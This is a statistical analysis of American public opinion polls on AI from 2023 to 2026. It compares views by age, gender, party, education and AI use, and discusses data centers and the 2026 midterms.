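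The dip among middle age groups was much larger in the 2025 Axios Harris poll. According to The Daily Beast, 91% of Boomers, 74% of Gen Z and 63% of Millennials wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. Older people were clearly the most cautious in that poll, whereas in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll the young were more likely to object to the pace.

Opinion changed between the two polls. In Pew's series, the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned about AI rose 8 points from June 2025 to June 2026, while the share among those 65 and over rose 3 points. If Axios Harris asked its question again today, more than 74% of Gen Z would probably give the cautious answer, but that share would have to rise 17 points to match the Boomers of 2025.

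The wording of the question probably explains more of the reversal than the passage of time does. The Axios Harris question linked speed with mistakes and didn't let respondents say the present pace was about right. In December 2025, Fox News instead gave competition with China as the reason for speed, and voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to choose the slower pace. Older people may be especially unwilling to accept mistakes in exchange for speed, but more willing than the young to hurry because of competition. YouGov's result from May 2026 also counts against a simple change of opinion, because older respondents were still more likely to object to the pace a year later. Harris would have to repeat its 2025 question word for word to settle the matter.

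### Why young adults expect more harm

Young adults use chatbots more than any other age group, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain their pessimism. Worry about jobs is a more likely explanation, and the timing fits. McClain and Park found that the share of under-30s expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup measured a rise from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share of young adults expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

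In both series, though, younger people were catching up with older people. In 2026, Pew found that 74% of people aged 30–49 and 72% of those aged 50–64 expected fewer jobs, about the same as the under-30s. Yet these groups are about 10 points less pessimistic about society than the under-30s, so expecting fewer jobs is not enough by itself to make people pessimistic. Quinnipiac is the main exception to the pattern of similar job expectations across ages, with 81% of Gen Z expecting fewer job opportunities, compared with 71% of Millennials and 67% of Generation X.

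Young adults do not seem more worried than older adults about their own jobs. Among employed people in the Quinnipiac poll, 26% of Gen Z worried that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 34% of Millennials, 25% of Generation X and 35% of Boomers. The four groups together included only 800 workers, so these differences may be due to chance. In the spring Annenberg wave, 29% of adults under 30 worried about losing their job or some of their hours, compared with 44% of those aged 30–49. Leaving out people who said they were not working raises the figures to 33% and 48%.

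YouGov's figure of 60% for under-30s, compared with 51% for all adults, seems to contradict this. But YouGov asked about jobs that respondents and their families depend on, which for a student may mean a parent's job. None of the three questions covers the fear of never getting a first job in a chosen field. A 22-year-old waiter could truthfully say that AI doesn't threaten his job, even if he worries that it will stop him from becoming an illustrator.

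In the same YouGov poll, 45% of adults under 30 thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would bring economic gains that benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of those 45 and over. Overall, 74% of people who were very worried about jobs were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, while 55% of those who expected shared gains were optimistic. Young adults were especially likely to expect shared gains, but many also worried about jobs. They were the most optimistic age group, at 33%, although pessimists still outnumbered optimists among them. Expecting to share in the benefits apparently offsets some of the pessimism that goes with worry about jobs.

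Annenberg asked about particular areas of life, which makes it possible to compare jobs with the other explanations. The table shows the share of each age group that expects a negative impact over the next ten years.

| Area | Wave, 2026 | 18–29 (%) | 30–49 (%) | 50–64 (%) | 65 and over (%) | Youngest minus oldest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | summer | 67 | 53 | 41 | 35 | 32 |
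| Household utility costs | spring | 53 | 43 | 31 | 25 | 28 |
| Education and skills | summer | 51 | 44 | 37 | 29 | 22 |
| Creative arts | spring | 53 | 50 | 38 | 32 | 21 |
| Accuracy of online news | summer | 63 | 52 | 51 | 43 | 20 |
| Employment and jobs | summer | 69 | 57 | 60 | 50 | 19 |
| Mental health | spring | 53 | 55 | 40 | 41 | 12 |
| Privacy and data security | summer | 72 | 72 | 68 | 64 | 8 |

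Age groups differ most on the environment. Part of the 32-point difference comes from older people who were not sure, but the difference is still 25 points without them. Adults under 30 also differ most from the next age group on the environment, by 14 points, which is more than chance would easily produce. Utility costs show the second-largest age difference, and data centers could be the source of both worries. In the summer wave, 70% of adults under 30 opposed local data centers, compared with 57% to 60% in the older groups. YouGov again found the opposite, with 50% of adults under 30 opposed and 62% of older adults.

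Environmental worry is a less convincing explanation for the *rise* in young people's concern. Between spring and summer, opposition to data centers grew by 12 points among Annenberg's youngest respondents and by 16 points among its oldest. Over the same months, the share of the youngest expecting AI to harm the country did not rise. In many surveys, young adults are also more likely than older ones to be Democrats, and Democrats worry more about AI's environmental effects, so party may explain some of the age difference in the table.

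Surveys differ on whether worry about AI in education declines with age. It falls steadily in Annenberg's figures, but Quinnipiac found that 68% of Gen Z and 67% of Gen X expected AI to do more harm than good in education. Most of Gen X left school decades ago, so recent experience of AI in the classroom can't be the only reason for this worry, though it may be a reason for parents as well as students.

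Relationships have the weakest support of the four. McClain and Park cite earlier Pew research in which under-30s largely expected AI to make human connection harder. But when Pew asked how chatbots affected people's own relationships, the answers differed little by age, even though 20% of adults under 30 sometimes use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. Under-30s in the Annenberg survey were also no more worried about mental health than people aged 30–49.

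Creativity may matter more. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 20% of adults under 30 said chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. Far fewer older people use chatbots, so it is fairer to compare only users, among whom the shares are about 30% and 9%.

These comparisons show which worries are common among the young, but they don't establish that those worries cause their overall pessimism. Someone who dislikes AI in general may answer "negative" for many areas. In the summer, Annenberg asked the same people about six areas and about the country as a whole, so a regression on its data could show how much of the age difference in overall pessimism remains among people who give the same answers on jobs, education and the environment.

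### Age or generation

Adults under 30 in 2026 were born between about 1997 and 2008, the same years Quinnipiac uses for Gen Z. A single survey therefore cannot show whether they are pessimistic because they are young or because of when they were born. Their pessimism should last into middle age if it comes from when they were born, but if it comes from being young, it should fade as they get older and appear in the next group of 20-year-olds.

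Repeating the survey for many years helps less than one might expect. Suppose that concern depends on age, on the year of the survey and on the year of birth:

concern = a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

Since birth year is survey year minus age, this is the same as

concern = (a − c) × age + (p + c) × survey year

Researchers can estimate the two quantities in brackets from the data, but not a, p and c separately, because adding 1 to both a and c and subtracting 1 from p would fit every survey equally well. To separate the three, they need an assumption from outside the data, for example that one of them has no steady trend.

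Most of the 26-point rise in concern among 18–29-year-olds in Pew's surveys between December 2022 and June 2026 must have come from young people changing their minds, rather than from new people entering the age group. The group covers twelve birth years, and about three and a half of them were replaced over that period. If each cohort's views had stayed fixed, producing the rise would have required concern to be 89 points higher among the people who entered the group than among those who left.

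It is unclear why young adults kept growing more concerned after 2023, when concern in the older groups levelled off or fell. They may have reacted more strongly because they were entering the job market during a wave of automation, which would be an effect of life stage, or because they had grown up with social media, which would be an effect of generation. Pew could help distinguish these explanations by publishing its results by single year of age and following the people who turn 30. A quicker test would compare people of the same age, such as 24-year-olds with secure jobs and those still looking for one. If only the job-seekers had grown more pessimistic, life stage would be the better explanation.

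### Women and men

Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that 68% of women and 58% of men say AI is advancing too quickly. Each group has about 2,500 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. Fox News also found that women were more likely than men to favour a slower pace, and mothers more likely than fathers.

In Pew's survey, women and men differed more in whether they expected AI to have a positive impact than in whether they expected a negative one. For society, 11% of women and 22% of men expected a positive impact, while 43% of women and 36% of men expected a negative one. For their own lives, the difference was 12 points for a positive impact and 6 for a negative one.

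Quinnipiac found that women were more worried than men on nearly every subject. They were more likely to be very concerned about AI (44% to 32%), to expect AI to do more harm than good in health care (53% to 36%) and, if employed, to fear that AI would make their job obsolete (39% to 23%). But 75% of women and 72% of men said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a difference well within the margin of error. This gap may be small because many of the less worried men also want more regulation.

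In the December Fox News poll, women and younger voters leaned toward letting the technology industry monitor its own creations, while men and voters 65 and over preferred oversight by Congress. The groups most in favour of going slowly were therefore more willing to leave oversight to the companies. They may have chosen the industry because it understands the technology or because they did not want politicians in charge, but the poll results don't show which.

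Women are now almost as likely as men to use AI chatbots. Pew found that 47% of women and 50% of men used them in 2026, up from 28% and 39% two years earlier. Men still use them more often (27% use them daily, compared with 20% of women) and are more likely to say chatbots help their productivity (35% compared with 25%).

Pew, Quinnipiac and Fox News report gender gaps without adjusting for AI use, party or anything else. The amount a characteristic contributes to a gap is roughly the difference in how common it is among women and men, multiplied by the difference in opinion associated with it. Even if daily users were 30 points less likely than everyone else to say "too quickly", the 7-point difference in daily use would account for only about 2 of the 10 points between women and men. In September, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say "too fast". If women were 10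 points more likely than men to be Democrats and 10 points less likely to be Republicans, party would account for about another 2 points, leaving more than half of the gap unexplained.

Knowledge about AI does not seem to explain the gender gap either. In the Quinnipiac poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned, at 50%, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Women claimed slightly less knowledge than men, which by this pattern would make them about 1 point less likely to be very concerned, but they were 12 points more likely. Pew also reports a gender gap among AI experts. The gap in concern would therefore probably remain after controlling for AI use, party and knowledge, though a regression on the individual answers could still find that other differences, such as occupation or having children, explain some of what is left.

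## Differences by political affiliation

Most Democrats and most Republicans say AI is moving too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it, but the partisan gap on these questions ranges from 5 points in one 2026 poll to 24 in another. In 2023, the parties barely differed on whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's news item, reports a YouGov survey in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said it could. In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025).

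In the table, a positive gap means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Answer | Survey | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten human existence | YouGov, summer 2023 | 75 | 78 | −3 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | UMass, April 2025 | 60 | 53 | 7 |
| Pessimistic about AI's long-term effects | YouGov, early May 2026 | 59 | 46 | 13 |
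| AI will have a negative impact on the country | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, early May 2026 | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, late May 2026 | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | UMass, April 2025 | 66 | 54 | 12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, spring 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |
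| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, summer 2026 | 80 | 58 | 22 |

In five polls on the pace of AI from Fox News, YouGov and AP-NORC, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favour caution, though the size of the gap varied. Balara (2025) reports that Democrats were more likely to prefer careful development in the December Fox News poll, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that they were more likely to answer "too fast".

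The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release on its spring wave, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), reports that 72% of independents answered "too little", but the full results give 61%. The discrepancy may arise because the full results count people who did not state a party as independents.

### Is the issue bipartisan?

People who call AI regulation bipartisan usually mean that majorities of both parties want more of it. Shawn Patterson Jr., a research analyst at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said of the spring figures that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". Around the same time, The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, reported on a voter poll that found "a partisan divide" in views of AI. Republicans were evenly split, with 33% positive and 33% negative, while Democrats were 20% positive and 56% negative.

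Both descriptions can be accurate, because Annenberg's summer figures of 80% and 58% show a majority in each party and a 22-point gap between them. The majorities are useful to a member of Congress who wants to know whether voters in both parties would accept a new rule, while the gap is more useful for judging whether AI is becoming one more issue on which party predicts opinion.

The partisan gap can look larger or smaller depending on how it is calculated. In the poll that The Greek Courier covered, net favourability (positive minus negative) was 0 among Republicans and −36 among Democrats, a difference of 36 points, but the share with a negative view differed by only 23 points. Net scores add the difference in positive views to the difference in negative views, so they make most partisan gaps look bigger.

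Annenberg based its claim that AI is less polarised than immigration or inflation on yet another measure. In the spring it asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than President Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better, a gap of 65 points. That was the smallest gap of the eight; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

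But 65 points is still a very large gap. It mostly reflects what people think of the two politicians, so it can't be compared with the 24-point gap on whether the government has done too little. Annenberg has better evidence of low polarisation in the share who thought Harris would have done "about the same" as Trump, which was 22% in each party on AI regulation, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. A fair number of partisans evidently don't yet associate AI policy with either side.

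### The UMass regression and the CBS remark

Two organisations have reported that party matters little. Eichen and colleagues concluded that Democrats and Republicans "are of one mind" on strict regulation, although the two parties' figures were 12 points apart. They had expected a divide because the parties differ over government regulation of business. In a statistical model that controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology, they found that party had no significant effect on support for regulation.

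Ideology is the important item in that list. Most Democrats are more liberal than most Republicans, and much of what separates the parties on any issue is ideological. A model that holds ideology fixed in effect compares a conservative Democrat with a conservative Republican. Suppose that 80% of Democrats are liberal and the rest conservative, that the proportions are reversed among Republicans, and that 70% of liberals and 50% of conservatives want strict regulation whichever party they belong to. Then

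Democrats: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

Republicans: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

This invented electorate produces the same percentages UMass found, even though party has no effect in it once ideology is held fixed. The regression result is therefore compatible with a real difference between Democrats and Republicans. It suggests that party loyalty itself added little beyond ideology in April 2025, but doesn't prove that it added nothing. The article reports no coefficient or range that would show how large an effect the poll could have missed.

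CBS News said that views in its September poll "don't closely follow age or partisanship". But AP-NORC, which began interviewing six days after CBS finished, found a 22-point partisan gap, which is far too large to be due to chance.

CBS and AP-NORC were probably describing different attitudes. The CBS remark follows a sentence about what separates optimists from pessimists, so it seems to concern people's general outlook on AI, whereas AP-NORC asked about speed. Annenberg's summer wave supports this reading, since the parties differed by only 5 points on whether AI would harm the country, within the margin of error of about 7. YouGov's 13-point gap on pessimism, measured in May on the panel that CBS also uses, fits less well. CBS published no party percentages with its remark, and "closely" is vague, so AP-NORC's figures deserve more weight on whether Democrats and Republicans differ.

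### Where the parties agree

In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, most Democrats and most Republicans said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that growing the economy and competing with countries like China were highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say this about minimising environmental harm.

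Democrats and Republicans also agree on caution when its purpose is national security. Time reports a poll in which 75% of both groups preferred a careful, controlled approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The pollster described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, a description that would probably appeal strongly to Republican voters.

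Annenberg's questions about particular areas of life show how far the parties differ in what they expect.

| Expect AI to have a negative impact on | Wave, 2026 | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | summer | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | summer | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| The economy | spring | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Household utility costs | spring | 45 | 31 | 14 |
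| Education and skills | summer | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| Effectiveness of government services | spring | 37 | 26 | 11 |
| Children's safety online | summer | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| Privacy and data security | summer | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| U.S. competition with China | spring | 47 | 40 | 7 |
| Medical research | spring | 17 | 13 | 4 |

The partisan gap is again largest on the environment. Democrats and Republicans agree more about protecting workers than about what AI will do to jobs. Among employed people, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. A Republican who feels secure can still want the government to protect other people's jobs.

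Democrats and Republicans differ much more on how high a priority competition with China should be than on how they expect AI to affect it. Only 5% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on American competition with China, and about three in ten in each party weren't sure. Republicans' greater interest in the competition doesn't seem to come from confidence that AI will help the US win it.

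Oddly, Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI's impact on the country as a whole than on its impact in almost every specific area. One possible reason is that Democrats who expect AI to harm jobs or the environment weigh that harm against benefits elsewhere. Those benefits are probably in medical research, which 57% of each party expected AI to help.

### Why Democrats want more regulation

Part of the gap may depend on which party holds the White House. Someone who says the government has done "too little" in 2026 is criticising, among others, a Republican president. In Annenberg's summer wave, Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to say there was too much regulation (9% and 8%), but much more likely to say the amount was about right (31% and 12%). Some Republicans may have given that second answer to defend the administration's record, or because they dislike regulation and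 are content that there is so little of it.

The June survey in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) is a better test because some of its questions described safety checks as the work of the current government. The table shows the answers by party and 2024 vote.

| Position supported | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Harris voters (%) | Trump voters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing that the federal government has been arranging with AI companies | 56 | 65 | 60 | 61 |
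| A formal review process that White House officials are considering | 64 | 66 | 68 | 64 |
| Required rather than voluntary review | 70 | 62 | 71 | 59 |
| Safety review rather than a focus on helping companies develop AI quickly | 74 | 62 | 77 | 60 |
| Formal review rather than reliance on companies' own tests | 76 | 64 | 77 | 61 |

Support for testing that the government was already arranging was 9 points higher among Republicans than Democrats, while support for the general choices was 8 to 12 points higher among Democrats. The 9-point gap is within its margin of error, which is about 10 points if the design effect is the same for both parties. But the shift between the two results is 17 to 21 points among the same people, which exceeds its margin of error of at most about 14 points.

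Republicans supported a formal review process that the White House was considering as strongly as they supported the existing voluntary tests, so the tests being voluntary doesn't seem to explain their support. Concern about national security doesn't explain the reversal either, since the question about helping companies develop AI quickly also mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and Democrats led by 12 points on it. Some Democrats probably hesitated to give this administration influence over AI companies, even for a purpose they supported, which would fit the fall in Democrats' confidence in the government to regulate AI.

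Views of business regulation in general probably matter as well. If they do, the parties should differ more over what the government should do than over whether AI is dangerous. In the Annenberg survey, they differ by 22 points on government action and 5 points on danger, and in the UMass poll by 12 and 7 points. But Republicans' general dislike of regulation can't be very strong where AI is concerned, since they chose required review over voluntary review by 62% to 24% after reading in the previous question about the red tape it could create.

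President Trump's opposition to slowing AI is the explanation that best fits the timing, though there is some evidence against it. Between early May and late September, the share of Republicans answering "too fast" fell from 68% to 54%, while the share of Democrats barely changed (77% and 76%). The gap between the parties grew from 9 points to 22. This is the pattern we would expect if Republican voters were taking their cue from the president.

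The two polls came from different organisations, though, and the Republicans in YouGov's opt-in panel may differ from those in AP-NORC's random sample. The way the organisations sort people into parties is unlikely to explain the difference in results. AP-NORC includes people who only lean towards a party, and they tend to be less partisan, so its gap should be smaller. To show that Republicans had changed their minds, one of the organisations would need to have asked the same question in both May and September.

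Republicans moved away from President Trump on data centers. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that Trump has backed the facilities as public opposition has grown. The share of Republicans opposed to new ones in their area rose from 39% in Annenberg's spring wave to 54% in the summer, a change of about twice its margin of error. Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. Perhaps people rely on a president's judgement about how fast a technology they can't observe should advance, but on their own judgement about a building near their home. Experiments that randomly vary which politician supports a policy can test the influence of party cues more directly.

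The effect of which party holds the White House could be isolated by asking the same question, word for word, under presidents of both parties. The 2023 poll and the UMass poll come closest to this. In 2023, under a Democratic president, Republicans were 3 points more likely than Democrats to say AI "could" threaten human existence. Under Trump, UMass found Democrats 7 points more likely than Republicans to say AI "will" threaten humanity's future. The reversal is consistent with people worrying more when the other party holds the presidency, but the questions were also worded differently.

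### Divisions among Republicans

Republicans disagree among themselves about AI more than Democrats do. In the summer Annenberg wave, 58% of Republicans wanted more regulation and 40% thought there was enough or too much, compared with 80% and 20% of Democrats. 54% of Republicans opposed local data centers, 19% favoured them and 27% did neither. Republicans were also evenly split between positive and negative views of AI in the poll from early March.

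In the AI Policy Institute survey, people who voted for Trump in 2024 were slightly less supportive of safety rules than people who call themselves Republicans. For example, 59% of Trump voters and 62% of Republicans chose required review, while 26% of Trump voters preferred to leave it voluntary. The two groups differed by 2 to 4 points across the five questions, which is too small a difference to show a split between the party's members and the president's wider following.

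Republican politicians have been divided for longer. In 2025, an early version of Trump's tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1, according to Eichen and colleagues. Republican politicians then disagreed with many of their voters about data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) presents a scorecard rating members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

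Voters differ by party on regulation, but most in each party oppose a local data center. The scorecard shows almost the reverse pattern. The comparison is loose, because a Republican voter can support data centers in general and object to one nearby.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, after many of their candidates had campaigned against data centers. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, with hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Polling of voters does not fully support the conclusion that AI had become a partisan issue and that Democrats had won on it.

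Estimates of the share of voters for whom AI mattered range from less than 1% to more than half. The low figures come from questions that let voters choose only one issue. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. The founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said in a webinar that AI ranked last after the election, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The high figure comes from an NBC News exit poll, in which 23% said data centers were crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor.

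These results are compatible, because a voter who cares most about prices can also call data centers a major factor, especially if she blames them for her electricity bill. But people readily agree that a topic in the news was important to them, so the 56% doesn't show how many votes data centers changed.

Opposition to data centers crossed party lines. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. CBS says the opposition benefited Democrats, because most opponents of data centers backed them. This is weak evidence that the issue affected votes. The NBC exit poll found that 76% of voters were opposed, and in a Democratic landslide, most of a group that large would probably have voted Democratic whether or not the issue influenced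 them.

Local ballot measures let people vote on data centers separately from candidates. Opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or objected to it and defeating 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the webinar that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in the areas that passed restrictions. However, 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and places where residents have organised a ballot measure are likely to be more hostile to data centers than average. The results are good evidence that Republican areas will vote against data centers, but little evidence of how Republicans elsewhere would vote on safety tests or a pause.

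Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were AI boosters by its scorecard. We can't tell whether this hurt them without knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who won in similarly competitive districts. If that share was also around 87%, the losers' records would not be evidence that supporting AI hurt them. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" and later announced a halt to data center permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who attacked the halt as one "in name only".

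Other Republicans are moving in the same direction. After the election, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri backed a nationwide moratorium on data centers, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). If more of the party's leaders join him, pollsters can test whether Republican voters follow politicians on AI. One informative sign would be a rise in the share of Republicans who say AI is developing too fast (54%), with no matching rise among Democrats. Opposition to data centers would be a poor measure because most Republican voters opposed them before these politicians did.

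## Differences by education and prior use of AI

People who use AI often are much less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country, but only slightly less likely to want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| Answer | Wave, 2026 | Non-users (%) | Light users (%) | Heavy users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
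| AI will have a negative impact on the country | spring | 46 | 47 | 34 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | summer | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | spring | 67 | 70 | 60 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | summer | 71 | 70 | 63 |
| About the right amount | spring | 18 | 21 | 34 |
| About the right amount | summer | 15 | 21 | 29 |
| Too much | spring | 14 | 8 | 5 |
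| Too much | summer | 13 | 8 | 6 |

In the summer, heavy users and non-users were 25 points apart on harm and 8 points apart on regulation. The wave had 483 heavy users and 253 non-users, with a design effect of 1.67. The margin on the difference in expected harm is

1.96 × √( 1.67 × [ 0.29 × 0.71/483 + 0.54 × 0.46/253 ] ) ≈ 0.095

and the margin on the difference in "too little" answers is

1.96 × √( 1.67 × [ 0.63 × 0.37/483 + 0.71 × 0.29/253 ] ) ≈ 0.091

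The 25-point gap therefore has a margin of error of about 10 points, and chance can't plausibly explain it. The 8-point gap has a margin of about 9 points, so heavy users might be as much as 17 points less likely than non-users to want more regulation, or no less likely.

In the summer wave, AI use was linked more strongly to less pessimism than to less demand for regulation. One gap being clear and the other unclear would not be enough to show this, but the two gaps differ by 17 points. The margin of error on that difference would be √(9.5² + 9.1²), or about 13 points, if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated. It would be smaller if people who expect harm tend to want more regulation, as they surely do.

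The spring wave supports this less firmly. Non-users were only 12 points more likely than heavy users to expect AI to have a negative impact, and 7 points more likely to say "too little". But 23% of non-users had no view on AI's impact, compared with 5% of heavy users. Among people with a view, 60% of non-users and 36% of heavy users expected a negative impact, a 24-point gap, close to the summer result.

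Heavy users who didn't want more regulation mostly thought the present amount was about right, and very few wanted less. Non-users were about twice as likely as heavy users to say the government had regulated too much, a difference slightly larger than the margin of error in both waves. This is surprising because non-users were the most pessimistic group. Some may object to government in general, and some may have known little about what the government had done, since 47% of non-users had heard little or nothing about AI.

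### What heavy users still worry about

Answers to Annenberg's questions about particular areas suggest why frequent users still want rules. The table shows the share of each group that expected a negative impact.

| Area | Wave, 2026 | Non-users (%) | Light users (%) | Heavy users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | summer | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Medical research | spring | 27 | 17 | 10 |
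| Effectiveness of government services | spring | 40 | 33 | 24 |
| Children's safety online | summer | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| Accuracy of online news | summer | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Mental health | spring | 47 | 50 | 45 |
| Employment and jobs | summer | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Privacy and data security | summer | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| U.S. competition with China | spring | 37 | 43 | 45 |

Heavy users are far more hopeful than non-users about education, medicine and public services, where they can easily picture AI being useful. For medical research, 72% of heavy users expected a positive impact, compared with 31% of non-users. The two groups barely differ on jobs and privacy. Excluding people who weren't sure reveals a small difference (67% of non-users and 60% of heavy users on jobs, 78% and 73% on privacy), but it is much smaller than the gap in views about the country as a whole.

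Heavy AI users seem almost as worried about their own jobs as non-users are. In the spring, 42% of working heavy users worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 46% of working non-users. In the summer, 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed a new data center nearby.

If people are thinking of jobs and privacy when they ask for regulation, how much they use AI should have little effect on whether they want regulation. Annenberg has the individual responses needed to check this by comparing support for regulation among heavy users and non-users who gave the same answers on jobs and privacy.

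### Three readings of the link

*Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a report by the online polling company Civiqs, shows that opinion of AI changes steadily as use increases. Civiqs asked people how much they used AI in their personal lives and whether AI was a good or a bad thing.

| Personal use of AI, August 2025 | Share of adults (%) | AI is good (%) | AI is bad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 | 72 | 12 |
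| A few days a week | 13 | 57 | 22 |
| A few times a month | 16 | 49 | 31 |
| A few times a year | 14 | 30 | 47 |
| Never | 51 | 22 | 55 |

Daily users were overwhelmingly positive but too few to affect the national figure much. The national total of 35% is the sum of each group's share of "good" answers, weighted by the group's size. Daily users account for 4 of those 35 points and people who never use AI account for 11, so people who approved of AI were more than twice as likely to be non-users as daily users.

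Civiqs's groups don't match Annenberg's, because Civiqs left out use at work, while Annenberg asked about any occasion on which people "use or interact with" AI. That difference in wording, and the months between the surveys, may be why half of adults were non-users in the Civiqs survey and about a fifth were in Annenberg's. Civiqs also asked only for people's overall opinion of AI, so its results can't show whether daily users want fewer rules.

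At least three explanations fit the pattern in both surveys. Using AI may reassure people, because they find it helpful or less capable than they had feared. People who already think well of AI may be more likely to use it. Or some other trait, such as liking new technology or working in an office, may lead people both to use AI and to like it. Civiqs acknowledges that polling can't distinguish between these explanations. If using AI reassures people, public pessimism should ease as AI spreads, but if people who already think well of it are simply the first to use it, each new group of users will be more sceptical than the last.

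Pessimism about AI has grown as its use has spread. Quinnipiac University found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. This is only weak evidence against the idea that using AI reassures people, because the effect on national opinion would be small. Annenberg found a 25-point gap between heavy users and non-users in expecting harm. Even if every new user became 25 points less likely to expect harm, a 6-point fall in the share of non-users would lower national pessimism by only 1.5 points, which other influences could easily have hidden. The spread of AI is therefore unlikely to reverse public opinion by itself, whether or not using it reassures people.

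### What repeated interviews could show

Interviewing the same people twice makes it possible to set aside traits that stay the same. Suppose a person's pessimism at each interview depends on a fixed trait, on how much the person uses AI at the time, and on chance:

pessimism = trait + b × use + chance

Subtracting the spring answers from the summer answers removes the trait:

change in pessimism = b × change in use + change in chance

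If use and optimism were linked only through a lifelong liking for gadgets, people who started using AI between the interviews would show no change in outlook, and b would be zero. The order of events could help test the other two explanations. If optimism leads to use, non-users who were optimistic in spring should be more likely than pessimistic non-users to have started by summer.

Annenberg could run both tests on the 1,241 people it interviewed twice, but its report includes neither. The report does give the correlation between people's spring and summer answers, which was 0.66 for how often they used AI and 0.64 for the impact they expected it to have on the country, so many people gave a different answer the second time. Some had really changed, while others had only remembered differently or picked the neighbouring option. These false changes would push the estimate of b towards zero.

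AI use fell between the panel's two waves. Heavy users went from 38% to 34% of adults and non-users from 16% to 21%, so many of the people who changed groups were giving up AI rather than trying it. This makes it harder to tell whether use affects opinion. Someone who stops using a chatbot after reading something alarming about it will show less use and more pessimism at the same time, just as they would if giving it up had caused the pessimism. A third interview would help to establish which came first, but only randomly giving some people access to AI would rule out other causes.

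### Use and opposition to bans

Frequent use may make more difference to support for a ban than to support for regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 about possible AI systems that could perceive and feel from their own point of view. More frequent users of generative AI (programs that produce content such as text and images) were more opposed to governments discouraging or banning such systems. They were also less likely to think these systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without feelings. The regression controlled for age, gender, religiosity and political orientation. The paper does not report a link between use and support for regulating these systems now.

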